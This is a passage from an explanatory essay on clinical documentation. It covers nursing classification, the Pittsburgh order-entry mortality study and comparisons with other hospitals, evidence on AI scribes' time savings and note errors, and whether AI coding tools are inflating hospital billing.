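The obvious remedy is to add the unwritten work to the record. Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star examined an attempt to do this for nursing in their 1999 book *Sorting Things Out*. Researchers at the University of Iowa had created the Nursing Interventions Classification, a catalogue of several hundred things nurses do. It includes listening to patients, supporting them spiritually and using humour, as well as giving drugs.

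The researchers had a good reason to include humour in their classification. Hospital accounts often included nursing in the price of the room, so a manager looking for savings could cut nursing without knowing what nurses did. Work left out of the classification stays invisible, and nobody budgets for it or teaches it.

But once work is in the classification, a hospital can control it. For example, it can time how long nurses spend on humour, set a standard for it, or ask whether lower-paid staff could provide it. A nurse has to judge whether a frightened patient wants a joke right now, and that judgement is difficult to catalogue. Bowker and Star don't think this problem can be fully solved, because a classification needs enough detail to make the work visible but enough vagueness to leave nurses some discretion.

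Nurses already seem to keep some of their writing to themselves. Ngin, in *Recordkeeping Practices of Nurses in Hospitals*, distinguishes the records nurses keep for administration from those they keep for clinical work. Nurses find the clinical records more useful, but most of these stay out of the patient's medical record, while most of the administrative ones go in. The clinical records may be more useful partly because they are private, so a nurse can write a note like "daughter upset, go gently" without wondering how a lawyer would read it.

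Writing a practice down can also replace it with something simpler. *Technology and medical practice* (Heath, Luff and Sanchez Svensson, 2003) describes a study of emergency call centres where nurses assessed callers using an index that doctors had designed. The index was designed for one person following a formal procedure, but the nurses decided together and relied on their own experience. Another study the paper reviews found that computerised waiting lists did not account for the conventions hospital staff already used to manage such lists.

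If a hospital noticed that its doctors and nurses had stopped talking to each other, a shared round would be a better response than a box labelled "discussed with nurse". The round would give them a reason to talk without requiring anyone to describe the conversation, whereas staff would tick the box whether or not they had talked.

### Were these practices worth keeping?

We shouldn't count every practice that disappeared as a loss. The clearest case is the conversations that took place only because nobody could read the doctor's writing. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* pooled 16 hospital studies and found 54% fewer medication errors with order entry than with paper. Across the six studies that also looked at preventable injuries from drugs, there were 53% fewer injuries. The improvement is large, although most of the studies were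 simple before-and-after comparisons. The review also excluded studies on children, so it doesn't address the conflicting results on deaths in children's intensive care.

Private knowledge also has drawbacks. A three-word note that a doctor's partners understand is little use to a temporary doctor who has never met them, and even less to the patient. The night nurse didn't learn what a doctor had told the day nurse at the station unless somebody passed it on. The reading room gave radiologists a monopoly, because other doctors had to go through them to see the films. Wachter found his favourite teacher there both "exhilarating and terrifying", and a student who felt mostly terror might prefer to look at X-rays elsewhere.

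Memory is not a reliable guide to which practices were lost. According to the Leonard Davis Institute, Wachter told one audience that daily visits to radiology ended within a couple of weeks of the switch. *RSNA16*, a report of another talk, gives the figure as about six months. Either would be fast, and the reporters may be responsible for the discrepancy, but it is a reason to prefer the Baltimore count to anyone's recollections. Accounts of the old reading rooms also tend to come from senior doctors who did well in them.

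Better evidence is scarce because these practices were unwritten. If a hospital doesn't know that a conversation matters, it has no reason to count how often it happens before buying software that ends it. Researchers in Tampa and Baltimore had baselines because someone had thought to collect them. Campbell's fieldwork took place in hospitals that already had order entry, so the researchers could only observe the new arrangements and ask people about the old ones. Almost no American hospital still works on paper, so it is too late to collect the missing baselines there.

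## Did patients come to harm when these practices went?

Children transferred to a Pittsburgh hospital died more than twice as often after it installed order entry, most likely because of delays in treatment. Other hospitals installed the same vendor's software without any rise in deaths. Across many studies, electronic records seem to reduce mortality slightly, although most individual studies find no clear difference.

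### The Pittsburgh deaths

Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh switched to order entry over six days in October 2002. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) tested whether the change had saved lives. They looked back at 1,942 children who arrived from other hospitals for specialised care in the 13 months before the switch and the five months after it, most often with breathing problems or infections.

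Before the switch, 39 of 1,394 children died (2.80%), compared with 36 of 548 (6.57%) afterwards. At the old rate, about 15 of the 548 would have died, roughly 21 fewer. After the researchers adjusted for other predictors of death, a child's odds of dying were 3.28 times as high with order entry (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55). The unadjusted odds ratio was lower, about 2.4, so the later children don't seem to have been sicker, at least in the ways the researchers measured.

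The new procedure slowed treatment at nearly every step. Doctors used to write orders while a child was still on his way, but now they couldn't enter any until he had arrived and been registered. Joseph Carcillo, who co-wrote the study, says in *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006) that a handwritten order took seconds, while an order for a child in intensive care might now take 10 to 20 clicks. A nurse then had to activate the order, and the pharmacy had to process it. While the pharmacist was using the record, the doctor couldn't add another order, even if the child got worse. Nurses used to prepare urgent drugs from a cabinet near the bed, but the hospital now sent all drugs through a central pharmacy.

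Entering orders also took doctors and nurses away from the bedside and from each other. The researchers wrote that interactions among the intensive care staff "remained fundamentally altered", according to Digital Health's *Increased mortality after drug entry system installed* (2005). Before the switch, staff had generally given critical drugs within the recommended times, but afterwards fewer than half of the patients got antibiotics and drugs to support their circulation in time.

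Yet the system was doing what the hospital had bought it to do. The Hospitalist's *CODE PINK* (2006) notes that another study at the same hospital had found significantly fewer injuries from drugs after the switch. Both findings can be true, because a child who gets the right dose of the right antibiotic too late is not counted as injured by a drug. Speed was an omitted attribute that paper had provided without anyone having to ask for it. Han and colleagues concluded that hospitals installing order entry should track deaths as well as medication errors.

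### Objections to the study

In their letter to the journal, *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006) pointed out that the hospital had changed five things at once. It installed order entry, stopped doctors from ordering before a child arrived, centralised the pharmacy, separated doctors from nurses while orders were being written, and gave staff new roles. The study can't show which of these mattered. This is a good objection to blaming the software alone, but a weaker defence of the project, because the hospital made at least some of the other changes to suit the software.

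Han and colleagues conceded that their design couldn't establish cause and effect, that transferred children differ from other patients, and that five months is a short time. Those months also ran from October to March, when more children might have been dying anyway, but the association remained when the researchers compared them with the same months a year earlier.

Critics gave more weight to the short follow-up. Sittig, Ash and colleagues (2006), in *Lessons from "Unexpected increased mortality after implementation"*, argued that order entry is prone to fail because it disrupts working practices that staff have developed over many years. On this view, five months wasn't long enough for the Pittsburgh staff to adapt. Christopher Longhurst, who led a later study at Stanford, says in Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013) that the whole rise in mortality came from the first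 three months. According to the magazine, Pittsburgh reversed it.

The improvements in the sixth month limited how long the harm lasted, but they came too late to help a child who died in the second. The timing suggests that the new system had made it harder for staff to work quickly, not that they had gradually stopped aiming for speed.

The number of deaths was small, but the confidence interval is far enough from 1 that chance is an unlikely explanation. Another change in the same autumn is harder to rule out, because this was a simple before-and-after study and Han and colleagues had no second hospital to compare with.

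### Other hospitals

Three other studies addressed the same question elsewhere. *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) covered a children's intensive care unit in Seattle. *Mortality before and after initiation of a computerized physician order entry system* (Keene, Ashton and colleagues, 2007) covered newborns and older children in intensive care at Montefiore Medical Center. *Implementation of Computerized Physician Order Entry for Critical Patients* (Brunette, Tersteeg and colleagues) covered critically ill patients of all ages in a Minneapolis emergency department.

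| Hospital and patients | Months after the switch | Died before | Died after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, transferred children | 5 | 2.80% | 6.57% |
| Seattle, all children in intensive care | 13 | 4.22% | 3.46% |
| Seattle, transferred children only | 13 | 9.6% | 6.29% |
| Montefiore, children in intensive care | 6 | 3.16% | 2.41% |
| Minneapolis, critically ill emergency patients | 12 | 10.32% | 10.31% |

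Only the Pittsburgh change is statistically significant. In Seattle, deaths tended to fall in the first five months as well, so the longer follow-up doesn't obscure an early rise.

Seattle used the same system as Pittsburgh, but before installing it, its leaders met their Pittsburgh counterparts and went through what had gone wrong there. They met about two years before the Pittsburgh results were published. As a result, Del Beccaro and colleagues report, Seattle prepared order sets (ready-made groups of orders for common situations) so that doctors had less to enter. It also kept a way to get drugs in an emergency without using the computer, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face.

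The Seattle and Pittsburgh results are hard to compare. The Seattle study had only 284 transferred children, and its death rates imply that fewer than 30 of them died. Even before the switch, these children were much more likely to die than Pittsburgh's, presumably because the Seattle study included only those admitted to intensive care. In *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues, 2006), seven experts reviewed both studies and called them "almost non-comparable" rather than contradictory.

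The Montefiore study is also small, with nine deaths after the switch, but its result is more definite. The adjusted odds ratio for death was 0.71, with a confidence interval from 0.32 to 1.57. The top of that interval is below 1.94, the bottom of Pittsburgh's. Installing order entry therefore doesn't always triple the odds of death.

### A fall in deaths at Stanford

Longhurst's hospital, Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford, reported that deaths fell after it switched in November 2007. It used software from Cerner, which had also supplied Pittsburgh and Seattle. Adjusted mortality was 20% lower over the next 18 months, or about 36 fewer deaths, according to the hospital's *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010). The study included nearly 100,000 discharges, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.8% to a fall of 40%, so the true effect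 could have been tiny.

The hospital had spent 18 months planning and tested the system alongside the paper process before relying on it. Like Pittsburgh, it found that staff couldn't register premature babies fast enough to order for them by computer, so it left those orders on paper for six months, Longhurst says in Today's Hospitalist's *Finally, some good news about CPOE* (2010). He thinks going paperless for its own sake is a mistake.

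Drug injuries probably don't explain the fall in deaths at Stanford, where they were already rare and their rate didn't change significantly. Longhurst's two main hypotheses are that doctors made better decisions because they could read nurses' notes without going to the bedside, and that faster treatment saved lives. Urgent drugs reached patients about 20% sooner because orders no longer had to wait for someone to carry them. If speed did save lives, changes in speed may explain both the deaths in Pittsburgh and the improvement at Stanford, and counting medication errors wouldn't have revealed this at either hospital.

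Both hypotheses may be wrong. The hospital was also introducing rapid response teams, which rush to patients who are getting worse, and changing how it staffed intensive care. Longhurst stressed that the study showed a correlation, not a cause. The critics' complaint about Pittsburgh, that too many things changed at once, applies equally to this more welcome result.

### The software, the rollout or the practices?

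The choice of vendor can't explain the difference, since Pittsburgh, Seattle and Stanford all bought from the same one. But differences in how the software was set up could, because hospitals configure these systems heavily. Pittsburgh's doctors lacked working order sets, while Stanford built about 300.

A fast rollout isn't enough to cause harm either. Stanford also switched all at once, though only after long preparation. Barnett, Mehrotra and Jena (2016) studied 17 hospitals that each brought in a new record system on a single day, comparing the 90 days before with the 90 days after. NEJM Journal Watch reports no significant change in deaths, readmissions or safety problems relative to 399 other hospitals in the same regions. The comparison group makes this a better design than any of the single-hospital studies. But the study covers Medicare patients of every kind, and an average over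 all of them could hide harm to the few who need a drug within minutes.

The most useful evidence about the practices comes from Minneapolis, where the emergency department repeated Pittsburgh's best-known mistake by not letting doctors enter orders until the patient was in the room. This delayed orders by three to five minutes. However, most drugs were already in the room, doctors and nurses worked close together, and a doctor could still order a life-saving drug aloud and type the order in later. Mortality did not change. It seems that a hospital can use a slow ordering system without raising mortality if it keeps a faster way to order urgent treatment.

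In Minneapolis, the share of patients who eventually went home, instead of to a nursing home or rehabilitation centre, fell from 66.8% to 64.3%. Brunette and colleagues think this may mean that survivors were worse off. The later patients could also have been sicker, since more of them left the emergency room for intensive care or a scan. The department has since started registering critical patients before they arrive, and doctors can now place about three quarters of the orders in advance.

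Delay probably caused most of the harm in Pittsburgh, and the hospital could have avoided much of it with the same product. It is far harder to say how much the loss of conversation contributed. Seattle prepared order sets, kept an emergency route to drugs and encouraged talk at the same time, so its result can't show which of these protected the children. Talk may have mattered mainly because it was quick, since a nurse standing beside the doctor can start preparing a drug before the doctor has finished asking for it.

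### The wider evidence

The evidence that order entry prevents medication errors is stronger than the evidence that it prevents deaths. Prgomet, Li and colleagues, in *Impact of commercial computerized provider order entry*, pooled studies of intensive care units that moved from paper to commercial systems. Prescribing errors fell by 85% and deaths in intensive care fell by 12%, but deaths over the whole hospital stay did not change significantly. Prgomet and colleagues rated none of the studies as strong. Some studies also counted illegible orders or missing signatures as errors, and a computer eliminates those even when they would have harmed no one. For children, Ferranti, Horvath and colleagues (2011), in *Using a computerized provider order entry system*, note that several studies found fewer errors but few found a drop in actual injuries.

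Research on mortality leans towards a small benefit. Bogale, Derseh and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients*, reviewed 54 studies and could pool 42 of them. The odds of death were about 6% lower with electronic records (confidence interval 1% to 11%). More than half of the studies found no significant difference, and only two, including Pittsburgh's, reported an increase. Only four of the studies were randomised trials. A more recent review, *Digital solutions in acute medicine* (Subbe, Kinderlerer and Jani, 2026), still describes the evidence on mortality as inconsistent and considers the gains in medication safety better documented.

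One large study suggests early harm can turn into later benefit. Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein (2018), in *Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality*, compared American hospitals between 2008 and 2013 by how many functions, such as order entry, their record systems had. They measured deaths within 30 days among patients aged 65 or over with common conditions. Each function a hospital had at the start was associated with a death rate 0.11 percentage points higher. As those functions matured, the rate fell by 0.09 points per function per year, so the difference took a little over a year to offset on average. Each function a hospital added during the study was associated with a further fall of 0.21 points a year.

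The evidence for the later gains is more convincing than the evidence for the higher death rate at the start, which comes from comparing different hospitals. Those that computerised early may have differed in other ways. The later gains were mostly in small and non-teaching hospitals. In UCSF's *Hospital Quality Improves Over Time with EHRs, Study Finds* (2018), the researchers suggest that installing a record system may have prompted such hospitals to make other improvements too, in which case the software caused only part of the gains.

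All of these studies compare care with and without a piece of software, so they can't show whether anyone died because doctors stopped visiting the radiology reading room or because a note no longer explained why a colleague had stopped a drug. Harm of that kind would be spread thinly over many patients and years, and a study covering a few months around a launch would almost certainly miss it.

Deaths can fall overall while a specific harm increases. Around the time of Stanford's switch, infections from the tubes that carry drugs into babies' veins rose in its newborn intensive care unit. HealthExec's *AMDIS* describes a conference where Longhurst said that many of his colleagues came to blame the launch. The hospital had put so much effort into training staff to use the computers that it had paid less attention than usual to hand washing.

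## What do AI scribes give back to the visit, and what do they leave out?

AI scribes save American doctors about 15 minutes of note-writing for every eight hours of appointments. Doctors who use them report less exhaustion, and in one small study they looked at their patients more. But the draft notes often omit things said during the visit, and they can't include anything that wasn't said aloud.

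Most American clinicians don't use an AI scribe yet. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office, cites American Medical Association surveys in which the share of clinicians using AI for documentation or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026. The share using scribes may be lower, since these figures also cover coding tools.

### From conversation to signed note

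*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026) describes Note Buddy, a scribe built by Singapore General Hospital. Speech recognition turns the conversation into a transcript that shows who said what. A language model then condenses the transcript into a note, following a template the doctor has chosen or written. This usually takes 10 to 30 seconds. The doctor reads the draft, corrects it and copies it into the patient's record.

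Things can go wrong at each step. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a test of six products in Canada, found that side conversations and extra speakers affected the accuracy of both transcripts and notes. The language model also has to choose what to keep in the note. *For the record* points out that this requires judgement about what is safe to omit, whereas a transcript only has to be faithful to what people said.

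A template can turn a casual remark into a clinical finding. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (Huang, Jelich and colleagues, 2026) draws on accounts from 17 family doctors around Toronto of how they use scribes. One doctor's patient mentioned heartburn in passing, and the scribe's draft note listed it as the main diagnosis.

The doctor's review is the last chance to catch such mistakes. GAO reports that some scribes don't keep the recording, which makes it hard to check the note against the conversation later.

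### Minutes and exhaustion

The best evidence comes from two randomised trials published in late 2025. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) assigned 238 doctors in Los Angeles to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival called Nabla, or their usual way of working. Over two months, Nabla cut doctors' time in notes by 9.5% relative to the comparison group. DAX cut it by 1.7%, which could easily be chance. Doctors used the scribes in about a third of visits, so the saving per scribed visit may have been larger.

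The doctors with DAX saved almost no time but felt at least as much relief as those with Nabla. Their task load fell by 40 points on a 400-point scale, compared with 32 for Nabla, and their exhaustion also fell slightly more.

In the second trial, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), 66 Wisconsin clinicians received a scribe in three randomly assigned waves. Time in notes fell by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day. After-hours work fell by about 11 minutes, but the drop wasn't statistically significant once the researchers excluded extreme observations. The share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Professional fulfilment did not rise significantly, according to the trial's conclusion as quoted by Consultant360.

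The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, was not randomised. It compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes with 6,772 who didn't, at five academic health systems between 2023 and 2025. Per eight hours of appointments, adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation and 13 fewer in the EHR overall, a fall of about 3%. After-hours work did not change significantly. Primary care clinicians saved more, about 27 minutes of documentation, as did those who used the scribe in at least half of their visits.

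A saving of 13 minutes is about half of the increase in EHR time since 2019 among the Wisconsin doctors whom Arndt and colleagues studied. But that increase came mainly from orders and messages. Scribes save time on a part of the work that had almost stopped growing, and the fastest-growing parts mostly remain.

Rebecca Mishuris, the five-system study's senior author, thinks the few minutes saved probably can't fully explain the fall in exhaustion, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*. The results for DAX support her view. Doctors may find it less tiring to listen without typing, even if they finish no earlier, and one of the Toronto doctors described the relief of having only one thing to think about at a time. But the doctors in both trials knew whether they had a scribe, so their answers may partly reflect enthusiasm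 for a new tool.

*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found that the share of its 263 clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with an AI scribe. This is a large drop, but the study had no comparison group, and a month is short enough that novelty could account for some of it.

Pooled reviews disagree about how much AI scribes ease documentation. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a meta-analysis of 14 studies that found documentation workload about 0.7 standard deviations lower with scribes. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* puts the time benefit at 0.24 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Both describe the evidence as weak or inconsistent, so the individual trials are a better guide.

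### Looking at the patient

Tan and colleagues measured eye contact by having observers sit in on 169 consultations in Singapore. The nine doctors, all experienced users of the AI scribe Note Buddy, each worked one clinic session with it and one without. They looked at the patient for 77.1% of the consultation with the scribe and 69.6% without it, a difference of about 50 seconds in an 11-minute consultation.

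The gain in eye contact is close to the loss in the earlier American video study of paper charts and computers. The similarity is probably a coincidence, since the doctors, countries and methods differed, but it suggests that a scribe can restore a meaningful part of the eye contact lost to the screen. However, the Singapore doctors chose which session to use the scribe in, and the observers knew when it was on. Doctors who know that someone is timing their eye contact may also make more of it.

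Patients mostly noticed an improvement. In Singapore, 27 of 39 patients said the doctor focused on them more, and none reported discomfort. But they answered in the clinic right after the visit, when criticism is awkward. In Wisconsin, 20 patients told interviewers that their clinicians seemed more attentive and explained things more clearly, but the researchers had invited 856 patients, so those with strong views may have been more likely to take part.

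Some patients would rather not have a scribe in the room. Seven of the Toronto doctors described patients who seemed to hold back because of it, and one patient refused to have a sensitive problem recorded even after the doctor promised to delete the recording. A doctor at a walk-in clinic also estimated that explaining the scribe takes two to five minutes with each new patient, out of visits of 10 to 15 minutes. On those first visits, the scribe may take more time away from conversation than it frees up.

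### What the drafts get wrong

Scribes tend to omit things more often than they invent things. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked doctors at the University of California, Davis, to check drafts from their own visits. Of 356 drafts, 18% left out something the doctor would have included, 11.5% contained something nobody had said, and 9.3% included something by mistake or attributed it to the wrong person. In 5.3% of drafts, at least one error posed a risk of serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft, for example, omitted a patient's account of losing weight and feeling tired.

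The doctors noticed no errors in about two thirds of the drafts. But they were working from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, so they couldn't report the omission of anything they had forgotten too.

Other studies give rates that sound much lower. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an analysis of 12,999 sentences that found invented content in 1.47% and omissions at a rate of 3.45%. These rates are per sentence. If errors occur independently, a 20-sentence note has about a one in four chance of containing invented content.

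Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration gave 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians the same recordings of five simulated visits, and raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The clinicians scored higher on every visit. For a visit about back pain, the clinicians averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the scribes averaged 20.3, Federal Practitioner reports. The clinicians also had only the recordings to work from, so the gap must come from how the scribes transcribed and summarised them.

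But the clinicians didn't have a waiting room full of patients, so their notes may have been better than usual. Ordinary notes are a much lower standard. The emergency doctors Berdahl and colleagues recorded often documented questions they hadn't asked. A scribe that wrote down only what it heard wouldn't do that.

In Ontario, evaluators tested 20 scribes on two simulated visits before the province approved them for purchase. All 20 had problems with accuracy, and 17 missed details about mental health, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). The Auditor General of Ontario concluded in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) that the evaluation was inadequate. Will Falk, a consultant, objected in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the tests used scribes from 2024, and that every serious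 deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes.

Falk's first point is a good one. The Davis pilot also took place in 2024, and language models have improved a lot since, so current scribes probably make fewer errors. His second point depends on how well clinicians review the drafts. At Davis, they changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of drafts unedited. These figures don't show whether the doctors caught the bad drafts, because a doctor can reasonably leave a good one alone. Taylor Anderson, who led *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025), told Federal Practitioner that no research has examined the edited notes that end up in the chart.

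### What a microphone can't pick up

Even a perfect language model would only have the conversation to work with. Fourteen of the 17 Toronto doctors described scribes missing things that they and their patients understood without saying. One doctor talked about weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure with a patient who had metastatic cancer. Both of them knew about the cancer, so it never came up and didn't appear in the note. Patients also say "it hurts here" and point, and the audio doesn't capture where.

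Silences are just as hard to record. If a patient hesitates for a long time before saying things are fine at home, the transcript may contain only "fine". *Beyond human ears* lists body language and visible distress among the things an audio scribe can't capture.

Doctors can solve part of this problem by talking more. Some in Toronto now describe what they find as they examine a patient, or summarise their reasoning aloud at the end of the visit. Ten of the 17 thought that scribes helped patients understand their care. This is a welcome side effect, because patients learn very little from an examination if the doctor doesn't explain the findings.

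But doctors can't say everything in front of the patient. One of the Toronto doctors felt a lump and told the patient that it needed further investigation, and only later added to the note that it was large, fixed to the chest and concerning. A doctor who suspects that a husband is violent can hardly say so while he is in the room. She has to remember to write it down afterwards, and nothing in a draft that already looks complete will prompt her to do so.

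A camera would help a scribe record pointing. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that used both video and audio to record simulated medication histories got 46 of 2,160 details wrong, only ten of them by omission. Such a scribe still couldn't record a suspicion, and patients who dislike the microphone may dislike a camera more.

### Is writing the note part of the thinking?

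Chen and colleagues worry that AI scribes take over some of the doctor's thinking as well as the typing. Dictation and templates changed how doctors produced notes, but doctors still had to put the case together themselves. A doctor who uses an AI scribe can sign a note she didn't compose.

One of the Toronto doctors, for example, said that while typing they would sometimes notice that a note looked too short and realise there were more questions to ask. Typing the note produced that prompt, so it disappears when a scribe writes the note after the visit. Five of the 17 also said they remembered their patients less well. The doctor who gave the example used to reread an old note and recall the whole visit within 15 seconds, but couldn't do this with notes the scribe had written.

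A doctor who writes a note herself starts with the patient and decides what to include, but when she checks a draft, she starts with the text and looks for errors, which makes omissions easy to miss. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that omissions are harder to spot than invented details because the rest of the note still reads coherently. But these can be hard to identify too. When one Toronto doctor found an unfamiliar detail in a draft, it wasn't clear whether the scribe had made it up or the doctor hadn't heard it. If scribes weaken doctors' memory of the visit, they also make the drafts harder to check.

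All of this is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Five doctors' impressions can't show how common the memory problem is, and most of the Toronto doctors had used a scribe for less than six months. Chen and colleagues cite early research in which people who wrote with language models remembered less of what they had written, but they acknowledge that evaluations of scribes have mostly measured things like productivity and burnout. Because these evaluations omit doctors' memory of their patients, a scribe could make it worse and still look like a success.

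Supporters of scribes reply that most note-writing never involved thinking. Sachin Shah of the University of Chicago calls it "clerical and administrative grunt work" in UChicago Medicine's *Studies suggest ambient AI saves time, reduces burnout and fosters patient connection*. He has a point, since templates and copying already supplied most of the words in the notes that Rule and colleagues studied, and importing a list of laboratory results takes no reasoning. A doctor who isn't typing can also use the time to think about what the patient is saying.

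This reply works well for the history and the examination, but less well for the assessment and plan, which contains the doctor's reasoning. A clinic could ask doctors to write the assessment and plan themselves and let the scribe draft the rest of the note. Doctors would save less time, but they would still do the writing that is most likely to involve reasoning.

### Where the saved time goes

On average, AI scribes seem to save some time even after doctors review the drafts, though some doctors doubt they save much. Rebecca Andrews, a physician, said in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* that the time saved "has now been replaced with the time that's required to review". Tan and colleagues counted reviewing, editing and copying the draft as documentation, and still found that documentation time fell from 5.3 minutes per consultation to 4.5. That saving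 is much smaller than in simulations. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, documentation fell from 36.3% of a simulated visit to 11.2%.

In Singapore, the saved time seems to have gone to patients, because consultations stayed about the same length while eye contact increased. It is harder to tell in the United States, because Rotenstein and colleagues didn't track what clinicians did with the time. They suggest that some of it goes to other work in the record, such as answering messages and reviewing test results, which would fit the fact that total EHR time fell slightly less than documentation time.

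Little of the time saved seems to go to rest. After-hours work in the five health systems fell by three minutes per eight hours of appointments, a change that could be due to chance. Among women, it fell by about six minutes, which was statistically significant.

Adopters also saw about half an extra patient a week. If a visit takes 20 minutes, that adds ten minutes of work, while a clinician with two eight-hour clinic days would save 32 minutes of documentation a week. So far, extra visits seem to have taken up less than half of the time saved. But none of the five systems required clinicians to book more patients in return for a scribe, and a hospital that wanted to recover the cost could easily require this.

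Since the trial, the Wisconsin health system has expanded AI scribes to 556 clinicians, and the number using virtual scribes, who are people taking notes remotely, has fallen from 250 to 35. This has also cut costs by $4.4 million. But clinicians who already had someone to write their notes had less attention to regain from the switch than those who wrote their own, and a human scribe can ask what the doctor meant.

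## Are AI documentation and coding tools changing what is billed rather than what is done?

A hospital that buys an AI scribe can recover the cost without booking more patients if the new notes support higher bills. Insurers have found American hospitals reporting sicker patients without giving them more treatment, at least for the few conditions the insurers examined. Nobody has shown how much of this AI caused. The best study of scribes found a small rise in what doctors bill, and about half of that rise came from seeing more patients.

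### From a fuller note to a larger bill

A woman might lose more blood than usual during a caesarean and have slightly low haemoglobin the next morning. If the doctor tells her to take iron tablets but doesn't write down a diagnosis, the hospital bills for a caesarean without complications.

In the same example, the hospital now uses an AI scribe and an AI coding tool. The scribe listens to the bedside conversation and records the heavy bleeding and the patient's dizziness when she stood up. The coding tool, which reads the record and proposes billable diagnoses, finds this note and the blood result and suggests "acute posthemorrhagic anemia", meaning anaemia from sudden blood loss. Somebody accepts the suggestion, and the stay moves into a better-paid diagnosis-related group, although the woman still goes home with iron tablets.

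The scribe recorded more for the coding tool to find, and the coding tool searched text that a busy human coder might have skimmed, but neither tool invented anything. Scribes have a similar effect on office visits, where the billing level depends partly on how many problems the doctor dealt with. If a patient mentions his knee on the way out and the doctor suggests a painkiller, the scribe records a second problem that the doctor might have left out of her own note.

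Vendors advertise that their tools raise revenue. *Ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race* quotes a 2025 announcement by the scribe maker Ambience Healthcare that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance", which means billing. Because a free scribe is now available, vendors have to compete on what their software does with the transcript. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, cite a coding vendor that promises a fivefold return on the first day with no change to how anyone works. If that is true, the return can hardly come from better care.

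### Anaemia on the maternity ward

In a March 2026 brief for the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of American health insurers, Wennberg and colleagues analysed claims for hospital stays by privately insured patients between April 2022 and March 2025. They counted only stays for which a complication raises the payment, and compared the tenth of hospitals where complicated stays had grown fastest with the rest. The share of complicated stays rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the top tenth and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the others.

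The patients might really have been sicker, so the researchers checked whether treatment had increased too. They chose anaemia after childbirth because doctors often treat it with a blood transfusion, which shows up reliably in claims. They split the hospitals by whether the share of maternity patients with this diagnosis had grown by more than 30%. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

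| Hospitals | Period | Anaemia diagnosis | Transfusion | Transfusions per 100 diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | Spring 2022 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 20 |
| Fast growth | Early 2025 | 12.3% | 1.2% | 10 |
| Others | Spring 2022 | 7.9% | 1.1% | 14 |
| Others | Early 2025 | 8.2% | 1.1% | 13 |

Wennberg and colleagues estimate that this one diagnosis added $22 million to maternity spending over the period they studied, but the association's article, *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, gives the same amount for a single year.

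Across all hospital stays, inpatient spending per member rose by about 9% between 2023 and 2024, and they attribute about a fifth of the increase to more intensive coding without a corresponding increase in care. They estimated this by comparing actual spending with what it would have been if the share of complicated stays had remained at its 2022–23 level. This method attributes the entire rise in complicated stays to coding, even if some patients really were sicker.

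The strongest evidence in the brief is an audit, because the auditors read patients' charts as well as claims. One of the association's insurers reviewed maternity cases at a hospital system among the country's largest outliers. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of the system's maternity patients with the anaemia diagnosis had risen from 2.9% to 23.5%. Fewer than 20% of the cases reviewed met clinical criteria. If that rate applies to all the system's cases, the auditors would accept the diagnosis for fewer than 5% of its maternity patients, and most of the rise would be unsupported.

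The audit has obvious weaknesses. The insurer saves money when a diagnosis fails the audit, and its own obstetrician helped with the review. Wennberg and colleagues don't give the number of cases or the criteria. The insurer also doesn't report auditing records from before the rise, and diagnoses in those records might have failed just as often. And we can learn little about ordinary hospitals from an extreme outlier.

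### Catching up or overshooting?

The fast-growing hospitals seem to have been missing cases at the start. In 2022 they diagnosed anaemia about half as often as the other hospitals but gave almost as many transfusions, which suggests they were recording mainly the severe cases.

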